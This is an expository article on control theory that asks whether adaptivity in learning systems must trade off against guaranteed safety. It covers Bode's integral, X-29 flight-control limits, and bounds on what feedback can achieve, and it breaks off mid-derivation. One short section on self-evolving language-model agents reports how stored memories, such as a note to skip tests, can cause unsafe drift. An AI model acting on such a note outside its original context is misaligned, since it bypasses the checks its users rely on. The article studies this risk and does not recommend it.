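# Is there a conservation law between adaptivity and guaranteed safety in learning systems?

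## What a conservation law would mean for a system that learns

A conservation law between adaptivity and guaranteed safety would be a theorem that the more a learning system can change its behaviour in response to data it gathers in operation, the less safety anyone can guarantee beforehand. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a machine or process by measuring what it does and correcting it. Control theorists have proved results showing that feedback cannot improve everything at once, and they call some of them conservation laws.

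A carmaker that tunes its cruise control once and then locks the settings can test that exact controller on hills and in headwinds before selling any cars. If the controller instead keeps adjusting its settings from each day's driving, then after a month every car runs on different settings, and nobody has tested most of them. The engineers can still examine the rule by which the settings change, but they then have to consider every course the learning might take. Better methods may remove this burden, or part of it may be unavoidable, as Bode's integral (the subject of the next section) is for feedback.

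### The feedback loop

In cruise control, the car is the plant, which means the system being controlled. The controller is the program that turns speed readings into throttle commands, and a hill or a headwind is a disturbance. The throttle changes the speed, and the new speed changes the throttle, forming a loop. The loop is stable if disturbances of limited size cause errors of limited size. It can become unstable if the controller reacts too strongly to a reading that lags behind the true speed. The car then overshoots the set speed, the controller cuts the throttle too far, and the swings grow. The loop is robust if it still works when the car differs from the designer's model of it, for instance when a trailer is attached.

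A small model makes this exact. Let $y$ be the speed, $u$ the throttle and $r$ the speed the driver asks for. Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides, works through a general first-order example that fits the car:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -a\,y + b\,u, \qquad u = \theta_1 r - \theta_2 y.$$

Here $a$ measures how quickly drag slows the car, $b$ measures how strongly the throttle pushes it, and the designer chooses the gains $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, then $\theta_1 = 4$ and $\theta_2 = 2$ produce the response Åström asks for, $dy/dt = -2y + 2r$.

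If the car's mass doubles, the same drag and engine force act on twice the mass, so $a$ and $b$ both halve, and the unchanged controller yields $dy/dt = -y + r$. The car still settles at the speed the driver wanted, but it takes twice as long. In this model the two gains keep the loop stable at any mass, and an engineer can verify that on paper before the car leaves the factory. This is a uniform guarantee, which means that it holds for every model the designer still thinks possible and that the designer makes it before knowing the true one.

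### What an adaptive controller adds

The gains would have to be 8 and 6 to give the heavy car the original response. An adaptive controller, which changes its own parameters from data while it operates, can search for those values itself. The version that is easiest to follow adds two parts to the ordinary feedback loop. An identifier uses the record of throttle and speed to compute $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, which are estimates of $a$ and $b$. A redesign rule then recomputes the gains as $\theta_1 = 2/\hat b$ and $\theta_2 = (2-\hat a)/\hat b$. These two parts form a second loop around the feedback loop, which keeps running.

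Some designs have no identifier. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early example, the MIT rule of 1958, which moves each parameter in the direction that shrinks the gap $e$ between actual and desired output: $d\theta/dt = -k\,e\,\nabla_\theta e$. The motivation came from high-performance aircraft, which meet such a wide range of conditions that constant gains might confine them to a small part of their flight envelope.

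Learning can also lead the redesign formula to gains that nobody has checked. Both gains have $\hat b$ in the denominator, and Åström warns in his slides that dividing by it is "very bad". Suppose the car crosses ice. The wheels slip, the throttle hardly moves the car, and the identifier settles on $\hat b = 0.01$ while $\hat a$ stays at 1. The rule then sets $\theta_2$ to 100, fifty times the factory value. When the tyres grip again, the controller reacts to every error with fifty times the original force. The loop is still stable under the first-order equation, but a real engine responds to the throttle with a lag that the equation leaves out, and strong reactions through a lag make a loop oscillate. Control engineers call such omissions unmodelled dynamics.

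Åström distinguishes continuous adaptation from two milder ways to adjust a controller. In tuning on demand, the settings change only when someone asks. In gain scheduling, a sensor measures the relevant condition directly and the controller looks up settings for it. An engineer who schedules gains by load can test the whole lookup table in advance.

It is harder than it looks to say where adaptation begins. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* quotes a definition from 1996 on which a non-adaptive controller relies only on prior information, while an adaptive one also uses information gained in operation. Yet even a factory-tuned cruise control uses the speed readings it gains in operation. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, avoids the problem with a definition broad enough to cover both. A feedback law is any sequence of functions

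$$u_t = h_t(y_0, y_1, \ldots, y_t),$$

so that each action may depend on everything observed so far and on nothing later. Constant gains fit this definition, and so does a neural network that retrains itself every night. Any such rule is a causal controller.

A limit proved for all causal controllers also applies to learning controllers, however ingenious their learning. But a learning controller, seen from outside, is also a single rule from histories to actions, and an engineer can in principle certify that rule before use. Saligrama (2026) states in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* that uniformity applies to the safety promise, and that the controller may still act differently in different worlds as data arrive. So adaptivity and guaranteed safety do not conflict by definition, and any claim that they conflict needs a proof.

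### How a language-model agent adapts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or searching the web. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides what can change in such an agent into four parts: the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets; its memory and context; its tools and skills; and its workflow, meaning the order of steps and the division of work among agents. An agent is self-evolving if its own experience updates any of these in a way that changes its later behaviour. *ReCreate* (2026) treats context separately from memory, which is useful here because context is the text in front of the model during a task, mostly instructions and examples, while a stored memory can return weeks later in a different task.

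Chen and colleagues note that the weights of deployed models mostly stay fixed. Much of the adaptation therefore happens through the other routes. An agent might save the note "the tests in this project are broken, skip them", which is correct and useful in that project. If the agent later retrieves it while working on a payment system, the same note is dangerous, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

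The cycle resembles adaptive control. The agent acts, receives feedback, generates candidate updates, and commits at most one. An engineer can map which values of the two gains keep the car stable, but cannot check an agent the same way because nobody can list all the notes it might write to itself.

### What a safety guarantee can promise

"Safe" can refer to guarantees of very different strength. Stability is one of these, and it is weaker than it sounds. A stable cruise control may reach 125 km/h before settling at 110, so stability alone does not enforce a speed limit.

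*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks three levels of safety constraint by strength. Each applies to a function $c$ of the plant's state and the controller's action that should not rise above zero; for a speed limit, $c$ is the speed minus the limit. A hard constraint requires $c \le 0$ at every step. A chance constraint requires only $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$ for some probability $p$ below one. At the weakest level, the designer only encourages compliance, by penalising violations or by capping their expected total over a run. A cap on the expected total can still allow a rare disaster if the other runs go well.

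To prove that a system satisfies a hard constraint, engineers often look for a control-invariant set, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. For a car behind a lorry, it could contain every combination of gap and speed from which full braking still avoids a collision. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) lists such sets among the main tools for certifying a controller, and adds that learning-based controllers often lack formal guarantees. The set depends on how well the brakes work, so a designer who wants a uniform guarantee has to calculate it for the weakest brakes still thought possible. The car then keeps a longer gap than most cars need.

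The strength of a chance constraint depends on the period that the probability covers. A controller that respects the limit with probability 99.9% at each step has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once over a thousand independent steps. Saligrama therefore bounds the probability of any violation over the whole run of $T$ steps, often by $1/T^2$, which is one in a million for a thousand steps. Setting that bound to zero gives hard safety.

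The appropriate promise depends on the damage a violation would cause. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions or voltage limits in a power grid. Hard constraints need accurate models and tend to make the controller overcautious. Soft constraints may be enough for errors that a system can recover from, such as going slightly too fast. An adaptive controller could well reduce the average number of violations while making a hard guarantee impossible to prove, so whether adaptation reduces safety depends on which promise is meant.

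### Four kinds of limit

A conservation law is a proved equality or inequality under which any controller in a stated class that gains in one quantity must lose in another. Lund University's *Lecture 3* calls Bode's sensitivity integral "the conservation law of feedback". Roughly, a feedback loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. For systems covered by such a law, better design can only change where the loss occurs.

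A threshold result, unlike a conservation law, proves that a goal is reachable below a critical level of uncertainty and unreachable above it. In Guo's example, the growth rate of the plant's nonlinearity determines whether any feedback law can keep the output bounded. Thresholds can be severe, but they don't specify how much stability must be lost for a given gain in adaptivity. Well below the critical level, a designer may be able to add adaptivity without losing any stability, which a true conservation law would rule out.

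Some proven tradeoffs disappear when an assumption changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself, can approve all genuine improvements and nothing else. When they cap the running time and the number of proposals, exhaustive checking succeeds, but only for a score measured under the cap. How useful this is depends on how far that score can be trusted. *Challenges of adaptive control* (2008) similarly separates difficulties that researchers have since understood and learned to mitigate from those intrinsic to virtually any adaptive algorithm. One intrinsic difficulty is that when the plant, the system being controlled, is unknown, the chosen objective may be unachievable in practice.

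Observed tendencies come last, and they have not been proved. Chen and colleagues cite tests in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, and they explain how selecting updates for local success could cause this drift. They say they are not claiming that usefulness and safety must be opposed. A tendency may be strong enough to justify caution with the next system, but someone might still be able to build a system without it.

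### A test for each result

To sort a result into one of these kinds, we need to ask what it trades off, which class of systems it covers, which assumptions it depends on, and what avoids the tradeoff.

The question about the trade assumes more than the others, because a law needs a number on each side. Safety can be measured in several ways, such as by the probability of a violation, but adaptivity has no obvious unit. Annaswamy and Fradkov recall that many definitions of an adaptive system appeared in the 1950s alone. Researchers therefore use substitutes. One is the amount of uncertainty a controller can handle. Another is oracle regret, the reward a controller loses compared with a safe controller that knew the true model from the start. Theorems about these substitutes apply to adaptivity only to the extent that the substitutes measure it well.

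The cruise control example is simple enough to settle completely. No single pair of constant gains produces the response $dy/dt = -2y + 2r$ at both masses, because the light car requires gains of 4 and 2 and the heavy car requires 8 and 6. This limit is a tradeoff between the quality of response with one load and the quality with another, and it does not involve stability. It applies only to controllers that must use the same two constant gains for both loads. A load sensor under the seats with a gain schedule avoids the limit, and so does an adaptive controller that estimates the mass correctly, so adaptation is one way around the limit in this case.

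## Bode's integral and the limits on any feedback controller

In the cruise control example, adaptation avoided a limit that applied only to constant gains. Bode's integral is harder to avoid, because changing the gains doesn't change its value. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) traces it to Hendrik Bode's work on feedback amplifiers in the 1940s and credits Horowitz with working out, in the 1960s, what it means for control. The classical proof covers only linear controllers with constant settings. Later proofs use information theory and cover controllers that learn, but their results are somewhat weaker.

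### The sensitivity function

Suppose a car drives over evenly spaced hills, which make its speed rise and fall. The frequency $\omega$ of this variation, in radians per second, is $2\pi$ divided by the time between crests. The sensitivity function $S$ is the factor by which feedback from the cruise control multiplies the speed error at each frequency, compared with leaving the throttle fixed. Feedback halves the error where $|S| = 0.5$ and makes it 50% larger where $|S| = 1.5$.

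To calculate $S$, an engineer follows a signal once around the loop and multiplies the responses it meets, those of the plant and of the controller. Their product is the loop gain $L(s)$, and

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{1 + L(s)}, \qquad s = j\omega \ \text{ at frequency } \omega.$$

$|S|$ becomes large when $L$ comes near $-1$, where the denominator of $S$ vanishes. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) explains that $1/|S|$ is the distance from $L$ to that critical point. At a frequency where $|S|$ has a high peak, the loop therefore amplifies disturbances, and a small error in the designer's model could make it unstable.

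Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of $|S|$ over all frequencies:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i).$$

The $p_i$ are the unstable poles of the loop gain $L$. A pole at $p$ means that some deviation evolves as $e^{pt}$ if uncorrected, so the deviation grows when $p$ has a positive real part. If $L$ has no such pole, the right-hand side is zero. The formula holds for a linear loop with one input, one output and constant settings, provided the closed loop is stable and $L$ has at least two more poles than zeros. The last condition means that the loop's response must fall off quickly at high frequencies.

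Since $\ln|S|$ is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, the two areas cancel exactly when the right-hand side is zero. Engineers call this the waterbed effect because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another.

The cruise control of the previous section shows why the last condition matters. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\theta_2 = 2$, its loop gain is $1/(s+1)$, which has only one more pole than zeros. Then $S = (s+1)/(s+2)$, and $|S|$ is below 1 at every frequency, so in this model the controller reduces the effect of disturbances at every frequency. The integral is $-\pi/2$, which matches a formula in Emami-Naeini and de Roover's paper.

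Adding the engine's lag removes this advantage. With a lag of half a second, the loop gain becomes $2/((s+1)(s+2))$ and the integral rises to zero. Feedback still halves the effect of a long, steady climb, but it now amplifies every disturbance faster than about 1.7 rad/s, by up to 11% near 2.9 rad/s. This is the waterbed effect, which the simple model lacked only because it left out the lag.

### Why finite bandwidth gives the law its force

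The best-known interpretation of the integral comes from Gunter Stein's lecture *Respect the Unstable* (1989). In the printed version, Stein (2003) describes Bode's formulas as conservation laws and proposes calling the conserved quantity, which had no name, "dirt", because engineers would rather not have it. He compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one frequency to another but cannot get rid of any. Modern design software makes this work faster, but it also lets the designer forget to check where the dirt went.

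Nearly all the dirt has to fit below what Stein calls the available bandwidth, $\Omega_a$, the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed. Some theorists objected that the law hardly limits designers in practice, because they could spread the dirt over an infinite range of frequencies in a layer too thin to matter. Stein answers that this would require the loop to respond very precisely over a very wide band. No physical system does that, because parts bend, computers sample at intervals, and the designer's model becomes unreliable as frequency rises.

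A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Take a plant with an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, so that an uncorrected deviation doubles about every 0.12 seconds, and suppose that the available bandwidth is 40 rad/s. Above 40 rad/s, feedback has almost no effect and $|S|$ is about 1. The right-hand side of Bode's formula is $6\pi$, or about 18.8. The lowest possible peak $M$ comes from spreading this evenly over the band:

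$$40 \ln M = 6\pi, \qquad M = e^{6\pi/40} \approx 1.60.$$

No linear design can have a lower peak, because the maximum of $\ln|S|$ over the band cannot be below its average. A controller with this flat curve stabilizes the system but amplifies disturbances by 60% at every frequency in the band.

Usually the designer also wants to suppress slow disturbances. Suppose $|S|$ must be 0.1 up to 4 rad/s. Removing dirt from that range adds to the pile in the remaining 36 rad/s:

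$$4\ln 0.1 + 36 \ln M = 6\pi, \qquad M \approx 2.18.$$

For a stable plant with the same bandwidth, the same suppression would require a peak of only about 1.29, so most of the difficulty in this example comes from the plant's instability.

Plants that first respond in the wrong direction, as some aircraft do when they begin to climb, must satisfy another integral constraint. Emami-Naeini and de Roover note that its weighting shrinks as frequency rises, so even with unlimited bandwidth, a designer could not keep the increase in sensitivity small by spreading it over a wide range of frequencies.

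### The X-29

The numbers in that example resemble those of the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. In some flight conditions its unstable pole reached 6 rad/s. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. In the foreword to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), a member of the programme remembers letters from technical experts advising against flying the aircraft because it was too unstable.

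Stein estimated the available bandwidth by going through the hardware. The sensors were good to about 120 rad/s, the airflow stayed predictable to about 100, and the actuators that moved the control surfaces responded well to about 70. The computers and the airframe, which began to bend, set the lowest limit, at about 40. Stein then assumed a curve for $|S|$ that rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1 = 3$ rad/s and stays flat from there to 40. For that shape Bode's integral gives

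$$M = \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{6\pi + 3}{40}\right) \approx 1.73,$$

which agrees with the value of about 1.75 in Stein's account.

Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that a loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. Stein's best curve allowed 35 degrees. Several design teams using advanced software had already failed to find an acceptable controller for the X-29. They argued heatedly before agreeing that the limit was real. The aircraft eventually flew with special relief from the specification.

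*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) checked this analysis against detailed NASA models of the aircraft. Grauer confirmed the figure of 40 rad/s but found that Stein's explanation for it was wrong. The airframe's bending modes began near 70 rad/s, and the computers were fast enough. The limit came mainly from an actuator lag at about 20 rad/s combined with the design of the control law.

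Grauer examined one model in three stages. The basic loop had an effective bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. Adding sensor dynamics and filters reduced it to about 16, and adding a compensator that offset some of the lag raised it to about 40. In all three versions the integral of $\ln|S|$ was 9.5872, which is $\pi$ times the model's unstable pole of 3.05 rad/s.

So the conserved total stayed fixed, but the bandwidth available for spreading it changed with the controller. Stein had treated that bandwidth as a property of the hardware alone. Grauer's result leaves open the possibility that learning could widen it. Uncertainty about how the plant behaves at high frequencies partly limits bandwidth, and data gathered in operation could reduce that uncertainty. A controller that learned the plant's fast behaviour might spread the same total over a wider band and so lower the peak. Lavretsky and Wise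 applied adaptation directly to Stein's problem in *Bode's Integral Theorem and Flight Control*, where they simulated a conventional controller with an adaptive addition on X-29 data.

Grauer's results also show that a loop with a high peak can still meet its specification. A peak below about 1.31 guarantees a phase margin of at least 45 degrees, but one of the X-29 models has a margin of exactly 45 degrees with a peak of 1.8. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, bandwidth estimates based on the hardware alone overstated the loop's robustness. Grauer concludes that the calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

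### Limits on the strength of the controls

Bode's integral assumes that the control action has no limits. Real controls have a maximum force and speed, and Stein points out that they can stabilize an unstable plant only locally, meaning for deviations that are not too large. For example, let a deviation $x$ obey $dx/dt = px + bu$, where $p$ and $b$ are positive and the control $u$ must stay between $-U$ and $U$. Once $x$ exceeds $bU/p$, it keeps growing even under the strongest correction, so no controller can bring it back, whatever it has learned.

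This limit constrains safety guarantees more directly than Bode's integral does. Every control-invariant set for this plant lies between $-bU/p$ and $bU/p$, and only stronger controls or a less unstable plant could enlarge that range. Stein's example is the prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, which crashed on landing in February 1989. Media reports that Stein cites attributed the crash to control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Stein suggests treating such a speed limit as a loss of available bandwidth for large movements. A controller redesigned to allow for that loss rejects disturbances less well.

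### Does a learning controller escape?

If a learned policy is linear and its training has ended, Bode's formula applies to it as it does to any other linear controller. Most learned policies are nonlinear, though, and an adaptive controller changes its settings as it runs. Neither has a sensitivity function in the sense above, so the classical proof doesn't cover them.

Writers sometimes apply limits proved for linear controllers to nonlinear ones. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, study a person balancing a stick, with a delay $\tau$ between seeing a movement and correcting it. For a stick with an unstable pole $p$, they prove that the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least $e^{\tau p}$. They add that this limits human performance regardless of how the brain makes its decisions. But their proof models the brain, which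 is a learning controller, as a linear transfer function. The conclusion may well be right, but proving it requires a theorem that covers nonlinear controllers.

*A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang, 2002) uses information theory to prove a version of Bode's law for nonlinear systems. It starts from a known fact about linear systems, which concerns a random signal's entropy rate, the unpredictability that each new time step adds. When the signal passes through a linear filter, its entropy rate changes by the average of the logarithm of the filter's gain over frequency. If the filter is $S$, that average is Bode's integral, up to a constant factor. Bode's law for a stable loop then means that the error signal is exactly as unpredictable as the disturbance that caused it.

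Entropy rates exist for nonlinear systems too, so this version of the law doesn't require a sensitivity function. Iglesias and Zang prove that the two rates are equal for a class of nonlinear loops that are stable without feedback. They write that Bode's result is "not a consequence of the linearity of feedback, but of causality". They published the approach as a journal article the following year, *Nonlinear extension of Bode's integral based on an information-theoretic interpretation* (Zang and Iglesias, 2003).

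The 2002 theorem still requires fading memory, meaning that an input's influence fades over time. An adaptive controller that estimates the plant in its first minute and relies on that estimate for years could violate this condition.

Martins and Dahleh (2008), in *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, state the principle in its most general form and call it a conservation law. Causal feedback cannot reduce the total randomness that outside disturbances add to a loop, but can only move it to other times or frequencies. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) extends Bode's formula to nonlinear plants and recovers the original formula for linear plants with Gaussian noise.

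For unstable plants, the initial state matters as well. *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (Martins and Dahleh, 2005) considers a linear plant whose measurements reach the controller over a communication channel. If the plant's deviation doubles at every step, the channel must carry at least one bit per step to keep the plant stable, and only the capacity beyond that can go towards suppressing disturbances. A channel that carries three bits per step therefore leaves at most two for suppressing disturbances, however the controller is designed.

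Advance information relaxes the limit. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, study a controller that receives a preview of the disturbance, as a cruise control would from a map of the hills ahead. They find a new limit that differs from Bode's by a constant. Better sensors can also help. In an example from Seron and colleagues, the angle of a pole on a cart is estimated from the cart's position alone, and the sensitivity peak is at least 40 decibels, a factor of 100. They recommend measuring the angle directly, because no estimator using only the cart's position can remove that peak.

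### Fang and Zhu's theorem, step by step

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, address learning controllers explicitly. Their plant is linear and moves in discrete steps:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B e_k, \qquad e_k = z_k + d_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the plant's state, $z_k$ is the controller's command, $d_k$ is a random disturbance, and $e_k$ is the input the plant receives. The theorem covers every causal controller that stabilises the plant, meaning that the mean square of the state stays finite. The disturbance must be independent of the initial state.

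The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix $A$ take the place of the poles. An uncorrected deviation along the eigenvector for $\lambda_i$ changes in size by a factor of $|\lambda_i|$ at each step, so the plant is unstable if any $|\lambda_i|$ exceeds 1.

The proof begins with causality. The command $z_k$ depends only on what has already happened: the initial conditions and the disturbances up to step $k-1$. Someone who knew all of that could predict the command perfectly, and the only surprise left in $e_k$ would be the fresh part of $d_k$. In terms of entropy $h$ and mutual information $I$, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, this becomes

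$$h(e_k) = h(d_k \mid d_0, \ldots, d_{k-1}) + I(e_k;\ \text{past}).$$

So the plant's input is at least as unpredictable as the new part of the disturbance, and it is more unpredictable if it also carries information about the past.

Next, Fang and Zhu show that this extra information must be large when the plant is unstable. The past includes the initial state $x_0$, so $I(e_k;\ \text{past})$ is at least as large as the new information $e_k$ provides about $x_0$. Summed over all steps, this new information equals $I(e_0, \ldots, e_k;\ x_0)$, the total information that the inputs contain about the initial state.

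For the size of that total they use a result from Martins and colleagues. With a single eigenvalue $\lambda$ and $B = 1$, the reasoning is short. After $k$ steps the state is

$$x_k = \lambda^k \left( x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \lambda^{-i-1} e_i \right).$$

If $|\lambda| > 1$, then $\lambda^k$ grows without limit, so $x_k$ stays bounded only if the sum converges to $-x_0$. Anyone who recorded the inputs could therefore estimate $x_0$ with an error that shrinks by a factor of $|\lambda|$ at each step, which amounts to gaining $\log_2|\lambda|$ bits per step. A plant with several unstable eigenvalues requires the total of $\log_2|\lambda|$ over all of them.

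The last step turns entropy into size. Among all signals with a given root-mean-square value, a Gaussian one has the highest entropy. A signal with high entropy must therefore have a large root-mean-square value. If the disturbance is Gaussian white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which means that each value is independent of the earlier ones, the constants cancel and the theorem reduces to

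$$\limsup_{k \to \infty} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e_k^2]} \ \ge\ \sigma \prod_i \max\{1, |\lambda_i|\}.$$

In the long run, the root-mean-square input to the plant cannot settle below the noise level times the product of the magnitudes of all the unstable eigenvalues.

Fang and Zhu's published proof has a gap. It replaces the lowest value that the information term keeps returning to with the term's average over time, but the two can differ when the term fluctuates. The gap is easy to fix when the disturbance is white noise, because the first term in the entropy equation is then constant. The bound then requires only that the highest value a sequence keeps returning to is never below its long-run average, which is always true. The same fix works whenever the entropy of the fresh disturbance converges.

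### How tight the bound is

For a plant with $\lambda = 2$ whose state the controller can measure, the bound is $2\sigma$. The constant rule $z_k = -1.5\,x_k$ reaches it exactly, so no learning algorithm can do better on this measure. The rule halves each deviation at each step, and the mean square of the state settles at $\tfrac{4}{3}\sigma^2$. The mean square of the input is then $2.25 \times \tfrac{4}{3}\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 4\sigma^2$, the square of the bound.

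The bound applies to the plant's input, which may not be what matters for safety. The rule $z_k = -2\,x_k$ cancels each deviation within one step and lowers the state's root-mean-square value from about $1.15\sigma$ to $\sigma$, but it raises the input's from $2\sigma$ to about $2.24\sigma$. Fang and Zhu prove a separate bound for the output. This bound depends on the plant's tendency to respond first in the wrong direction, not on its unstable eigenvalues.

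Fang and Zhu also derive a worst-case version, which is closer to a hard safety constraint. If the noise is spread evenly between $-D$ and $D$, the plant's largest input must be at least $D$ times the same product of eigenvalues. With $\lambda = 2$, no stabilising controller can guarantee that the plant's input stays below $2D$. They warn that minimising the mean square can be the wrong aim in a safety-critical system, because the ideal result is a Gaussian error, which has some chance of being arbitrarily large.

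For the X-29, Fang and Zhu's theorem gives a much weaker bound than Stein's calculation. Grauer reports that each of the aircraft's control laws ran 40 times a second, so a pole at 6 rad/s corresponds to $\lambda = e^{6/40} \approx 1.16$. The plant's input must exceed the noise by at least 16%, whereas the classical calculation gave a peak of at least 60%. The bounds differ because Stein's argument confines the useful action to frequencies below 40 rad/s, and the theorem has no such restriction. A controller that updates 40 times a second can in principle act on frequencies up to about 126 rad/s, and $e^{6\pi/126}$ is also 1.16. A learning controller cannot avoid the general bound, but Fang and Zhu's proof does not show that it must also have the higher peak.

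Learning can help when the disturbance has a pattern. Suppose each value of the disturbance has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. Then only 19% of its variance can't be predicted from the previous value, and for a stable plant the bound falls from $\sigma$ to about $0.44\sigma$. A controller that has learned the pattern can cancel the predictable part, but so can a fixed controller whose designer knew the pattern in advance. The gain therefore comes from knowledge of the disturbance.

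### What is conserved

For a linear loop, the integral of $\ln|S|$ is conserved, and designers trade disturbance rejection at some frequencies against amplification at others. For the wider class of causal controllers, the equality becomes a lower bound on how unpredictable and how large the plant's input must be. The white-noise bound depends only on the noise level and the plant's unstable eigenvalues, not on how much the controller adapts. A fixed gain of 1.5 and a neural network that retrains itself every night therefore have the same lower bound, $2\sigma$.

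Assuming only that the plant is causal, Fang and Zhu still prove that the root-mean-square input never falls below $\sigma$ under Gaussian white noise. This result covers nonlinear plants and does not assume stability, but the bound no longer includes a penalty for instability.

Two features of the main theorem limit its relevance to safety during learning. The theorem concerns long-run behaviour, so a controller could allow large deviations for its first hour and still satisfy the inequality. It also assumes that the controller stabilises the plant, which a controller that has to learn may fail to do. Suppose the controller has to learn whether $\lambda$ is 2 or $-2$. If it used the ideal gain for $\lambda = 2$ when $\lambda$ was $-2$, each deviation would become 3.5 times as large at every step, and the controller would have to correct the gain before the plant left the range from which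 it could recover.

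## How much uncertainty a learning controller can stabilise

A learning controller with strong enough controls can easily stabilise the plant whose $\lambda$ is either 2 or −2. Suppose the state starts at 100, disturbances never exceed 1, and the controller does nothing for one step. The state moves to about 200 or about −200, so the controller learns $\lambda$ and can then bring the state to within 1 of zero with a single correction.

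No fixed linear gain can do this. The rule $u = -ky$ multiplies the deviation by $2-k$ in one case and by $-2-k$ in the other, and one of these factors always has magnitude at least 2. If the two possible plants are $f(y) = Ly$ and $f(y) = -Ly$, a single gain stabilises both only when $L$ is below 1, and then both are stable without control. Adaptation therefore enlarges the set of plants for which an engineer can guarantee stability in advance, which counts against a simple trade-off between adaptivity and guaranteed safety.

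### Linear plants have no limit of this kind

The advantage extends to every kind of linear plant. *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback* (Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde, 2026) proves that for any bounded, closed set of linear plants, each of which could be stabilised if it were known exactly, a single controller with memory stabilises them all. The controller works through a finite list of gains. Each gain has a measure of deviation that must shrink at a set rate if the gain suits the plant. If it doesn't, the controller moves to the next gain. In a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot with five parameters uncertain by 5%, the list had 108 gains, and the controller rejected 23 before it settled.

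A control rule without memory can fail even if it is nonlinear. Take $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t$, where either $a=2$ and $b=1$, or $a=0$ and $b$ lies anywhere between −1 and 1. If the rule's action $u_t$ is always smaller in magnitude than the nonzero state $x_t$, the plant with $a=2$ never settles. If the action is at least as large in magnitude as the state at some nonzero $x_0$, then for some allowed $b$ the plant with $a=0$ stays at $x_0$ forever.

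These proofs assume no noise. With noise, proving that a given learning rule works can be very hard. The self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Wittenmark proposed in 1973, combines least-squares estimates with a controller that treats them as correct. Its stability was a longstanding central problem, according to Guo's survey *Feedback and uncertainty* (2020). Guo's Bode lecture, *Feedback and Uncertainty* (2019), explains that the obvious argument is circular, because good outputs depend on good inputs, good inputs on good estimates, and good estimates on good outputs.

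### The Xie–Guo theorem

Lei Guo, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has led a research programme on what no feedback law of any kind can do. Its best-known theorem comes from Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, and concerns the plant

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1},$$

where $f$ is an unknown function and $w$ is a disturbance of bounded but unknown size. A controller that knew $f$ could apply $u_t = -f(y_t)$ and leave only the disturbance, so all the difficulty comes from not knowing $f$.

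Xie and Guo measure this uncertainty with a generalized Lipschitz norm:

$$\|f\| = \lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \sup_{x,y}\ \frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{|x-y|+\alpha}.$$

If $\|f\|$ is below $L$, then for some constant $c$ the values of $f$ at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points, plus $c$. The norm measures how steep $f$ is over long distances. Jumps of limited size don't count, and every bounded function has norm zero.

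The theorem states that some causal controller keeps $y$ and $u$ bounded for every $f$ with norm at most $L$, every starting point and every bounded disturbance if and only if

$$L < \tfrac{3}{2} + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.914.$$

At or above this value, for every causal controller, some $f$ in the class drives the output to arbitrarily large values. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls this value the Xie–Guo constant.

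### A controller that reaches the limit

After each step, the controller that achieves the bound stores $y_{t+1}-u_t$, which equals $f(y_t)$ plus a disturbance. To choose the next action, it finds the past state nearest to the current one and subtracts the value stored for that state from the midpoint of the range of states visited so far. Aiming for the midpoint keeps the plant close to states where the controller has data.

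Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, gives an example that shows where the constant comes from. Let $f(y) = Ly + 1$, start at zero, and leave out disturbances. As long as the state keeps rising, the nearest past state is the previous one and the midpoint is $y_t/2$, so

$$y_{t+1} = \left(L+\tfrac12\right)y_t - L\,y_{t-1}.$$

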